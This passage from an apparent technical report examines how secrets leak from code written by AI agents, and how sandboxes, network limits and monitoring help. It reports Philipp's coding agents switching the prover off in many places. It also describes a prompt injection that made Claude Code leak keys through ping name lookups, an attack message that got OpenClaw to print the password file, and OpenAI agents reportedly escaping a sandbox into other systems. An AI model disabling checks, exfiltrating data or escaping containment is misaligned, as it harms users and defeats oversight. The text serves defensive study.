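The `^` gives 0 only if the two characters match, and `|=` records any mismatch. In practice, Python's library function `hmac.compare_digest` is a better choice because it was written for this purpose.

A type checker can enforce most of the rule by treating every branch condition, loop condition and array position as a public sink. The original comparison and the counting program then both fail, because each has an `if` that depends on the PIN. CT-Wasm builds this rule into a type system for WebAssembly, a low-level language that browsers run, though *DISARM* (2026) notes that CT-Wasm can't repair existing code. FaCT, a small language for cryptography, lets programmers write a branch on a secret and compiles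 it into code that does the same work either way.

Ordinary compilers can undo constant-time code, because they must preserve a program's results but not its timing. Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025) gives an example of code meant to fetch one entry from a table without revealing which. The code reads every entry and applies a mask that keeps the wanted one and zeroes the others. The compiler replaced the mask with a branch that depends on the entry's secret position.

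*Breaking Bad* (2024) reports leaks introduced by compilers in cryptographic libraries on every processor architecture, compiler version and optimisation level tested. The compilers replaced masks with branches and also added early exits to loops, which is the flaw in the bank's comparison.

Two kinds of tool address this problem. Some compilers preserve the timing. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) presents a built-in selection instruction for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, that stays free of branches through every stage of compilation. *Formalization of security* explains that Jasmin, a language for cryptography, has a compiler verified in the proof assistant Rocq, so proofs about a Jasmin program also give guarantees about its assembly code. Other tools test the finished program. *FreeSBee* (2026) uses both timing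 statistics and an analysis of the compiled file to check AES encryption after its compiler pass removes timing differences.

Even careful libraries can leak secrets outside the code they protect. Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, found a timing leak in how two major cryptography libraries, OpenSSL and BoringSSL, load private keys, which happens before the encryption code runs. In each observation the signal was several orders of magnitude stronger in BoringSSL, although its developers promise protection against stronger attackers. Brumley also found that researchers and companies use "constant time" to mean different things, so a library with that label may not provide the protection a bank assumes it does.

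### Whether models write constant-time code

A model can easily introduce a timing leak when comparing secrets in Python, because the usual way to compare two values is `==`, which isn't designed to take constant time. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes test cases that ask for a function to compare two tokens, which the model can write with either `==` or `hmac.compare_digest`. One prompt asks for code that doesn't leak through timing, while another asks only for a function that checks whether the tokens match.

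Asking a model for secure code may not be enough. In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models insecure, neutral and secure versions of the same Python tasks and checked the answers for cryptographic flaws. The secure prompts reduced some flaws but didn't reliably remove them. The study covers cryptographic flaws in general, so it is only indirect evidence about timing leaks.

A model can correct a timing leak more reliably if a tool tests for it. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 write cryptography and network software in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada. The prover established all 49,280 required facts, but none of these proofs covered timing. Philipp therefore added two timing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, to the agent's feedback. The second looks for statistical differences between many timed runs. If a test failed, the agent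 had to change the code. The AES and elliptic-curve implementations passed, as did two of the post-quantum ones.

Tests like these suit a careless author. A hostile one could write a comparison that is slow only for one customer, and the tests might never use that customer's data. Hostile code doesn't have to wait for a subtle mistake either. With `n` secret and `before`, `after` and `log` public, the ordinary rules accept this:

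```
1  before := clock
2  while n < pin * 1000000 do n := n + 1
3  after := clock
4  log := after - before
```

The loop changes only a secret variable, and the clock readings are public. But the difference between the readings grows with the PIN, so one run can reveal the whole PIN if the measurement is precise enough. Removing the script's access to the clock helps only partly, because whoever runs the script can time it from outside. The guarantee for TACIT, the Scala system for agents, excludes timing and termination for this reason.

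A bank could require constant-time code for its PIN comparison and its cryptography. The rule would be too strict for an agent's scripts, because it would forbid ordinary operations such as searching a customer's record for a word and stopping at the first match.

### Software and settings outside the program

The checker also assumes that everything around the program behaves as described. This assumption is easiest to break with *external commands*. TACIT can restrict an agent to a list of approved commands, but its types don't track what a command does once it starts. Odersky and colleagues advise approving only specific, safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

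*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack that made Claude Code leak a project's access keys through `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer responds. The attacker hid instructions in a source file for the agent to read the keys and then run `ping`. Before `ping` can contact a computer by name, the system has to look the name up, and the attacker put the stolen data into that lookup. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but `ping` was on the list of exceptions.

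A model could also accidentally write code that leaks a password by passing it to a program that records its arguments. The checker catches this only if somebody has labelled command arguments as a public sink.

*Libraries* pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since the checker assumes that the declarations people write for them are correct. Philipp's agents wrote code that the prover can't analyse, to open network connections and get random numbers from Linux. The prover checks only that the rest of the program uses this code according to its declared contract. The agents also switched the prover off in many other places. A blanket ban wasn't possible because the network code needed the prover off, so a person had to look for misuse.

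*Database and cloud settings* can make a correct label wrong after the program compiles. For example, the bank may label its log private, and an administrator may later give a contractor access to the log folder. The program doesn't change, so nobody has a reason to check it again. This is an easy mistake to make, and an agent that can change settings could also do it on purpose.

The *compiler and wrapper library* are also part of the trusted base. TACIT's reusable library has about 1,000 lines, few enough for people to review closely, but the compiler is far larger. Philipp's proofs apply to the source code, while the deployed program is machine code produced by an unverified compiler. A compiler fault is unlikely to cause a leak by chance, but a determined attacker can search for one that does. Processors can also leak secrets. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks used small timing differences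 to read protected memory.

### Calls to a language model inside the program

An analyser follows data through an ordinary function by examining its code, but no code describes what a language model does with a customer's record in its prompt. CodeQL and Semgrep, another widely used analyser, treat the model's reply as unconnected to the prompt, so they miss any flow through the model. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, which introduced PRISM, gives an example from OpenClaw, a popular personal AI assistant. An attacker sent a message containing a command to print the computer's password file. If the model turned the message into a tool call, OpenClaw ran the command. The program's own code did not connect the message to the command.

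A careless author can easily leak secrets through a model, because sending it a record looks like any other library call. Keeping the secret label on the model's whole reply is safe, but it makes even a reply about opening hours secret whenever the prompt also contains a customer's record.

PRISM and a newer tool, Sightline, try to determine which inputs affect a model's reply. For PRISM, Xu and colleagues examined 8,119 inputs to model calls in real programs and found that 7% left no trace in the output. PRISM's accuracy scores come from 353 pairs, each made up of an attacker-controlled input and a dangerous operation. Treating every reply as tainted found all 110 real flows but raised 243 false alarms, while PRISM's best version found 103 of them and raised about 39.

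*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's *attention*, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text while writing. Sightline records how strongly each part of the model attends to each input, and a classifier trained on labelled examples then estimates whether the reply used that input. This takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, whereas having another language model judge each input takes about 13 seconds and costs about 4 cents. Outsiders can't see the attention of closed models, but running the prompt and reply through an open model and using its attention gives similar accuracy.

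The researchers tested Sightline on prompts from 2,103 families of software projects that it hadn't seen in training. They set it to miss about 1% of real flows, and it removed 44% to 66% of the false ones, depending on the model. The best competing method removed 22% to 38%. The researchers reconstructed the inputs from the programs' code because recording real ones would have required each program's accounts and users.

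A proof in Lean also shows that weak attention doesn't guarantee that an input had no effect. An input that the model barely attends to can still determine the answer, much as a branch that doesn't run can reveal a secret. The 1% is therefore a statistical average that holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker can choose calls that don't.

In a replay of AgentDojo attacks, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels. With a policy that blocked actions influenced by untrusted text, none of the 34 attack calls got through. These attacks weren't designed to evade Sightline, and they tested integrity rather than secrecy. For now, its summaries seem good enough to help find careless leaks. If an agent might be hijacked, a bank should keep the secret label on the whole reply.

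The service that runs the model can leak the prompt as well. To save time, such services store their work on a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. A stranger can then send guesses and measure which ones get a faster response. In *Mirage* (2026), one such attack succeeded 92.4% of the time against a 14-billion-parameter model without defences, but only 6.2% of the time against a much smaller model, where reuse saves less time. Keeping each customer's stored work separate reduced the success rate of every tested attack to 1% or less. No check on the bank's program could detect this leak, because it happens on the service's computers.

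### What sandboxes, network limits and monitoring add

A *sandbox* restricts which files, programs and other resources a running program can use. Network limits restrict which computers it can contact. Monitoring records what the program does and can stop it. Each of these covers some of the check's gaps, but none replaces the check.

| Gap | Sandbox | Network limits | Run-time monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
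| Hangs and crashes | Holds back output until a script finishes | Little effect if the agent sees the result anyway | Notices a series of failed scripts |
| Timing | Returns results after a fixed delay | Little effect | Limits repeated guesses |
| External commands | Hides secret files from the command | Block unapproved destinations, including name lookups | Records commands and their arguments |
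| Database and cloud settings | No effect on settings elsewhere | Limit who can reach the database | Reports changed settings and unusual downloads |
| Compiler or library faults | Limits what escaped code can read | Limit where it can send data | May detect unexpected access |
| Calls to a model | Limits which records a prompt can include | Allow only approved model services | Tracks labels across calls |

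Holding back output works well against the counting program. If the sandbox discards the log of any script that doesn't finish, an observer learns at most one bit per run. A fixed delay sets the same limit on timing leaks, as long as scripts that exceed it fail in the same way as scripts that crash. An agent could still collect one bit from each of many scripts, so the bank also needs to limit the number of failures.

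Network limits would have stopped the `ping` attack if they had covered name lookups, but they can't stop a leak to a destination that the program is supposed to contact. For example, an agent has to send text to the company that runs its model, so any secret in that text leaves through an approved connection.

Sandboxes can fail too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal tests, escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. The sandbox is therefore another part of the trusted base, and a capable model may attack it.

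The most useful restriction may be on what a script can read. If the support agent's sandbox contains one customer's record and no PINs, a hang, a slow loop or a compiler fault can expose only that record.
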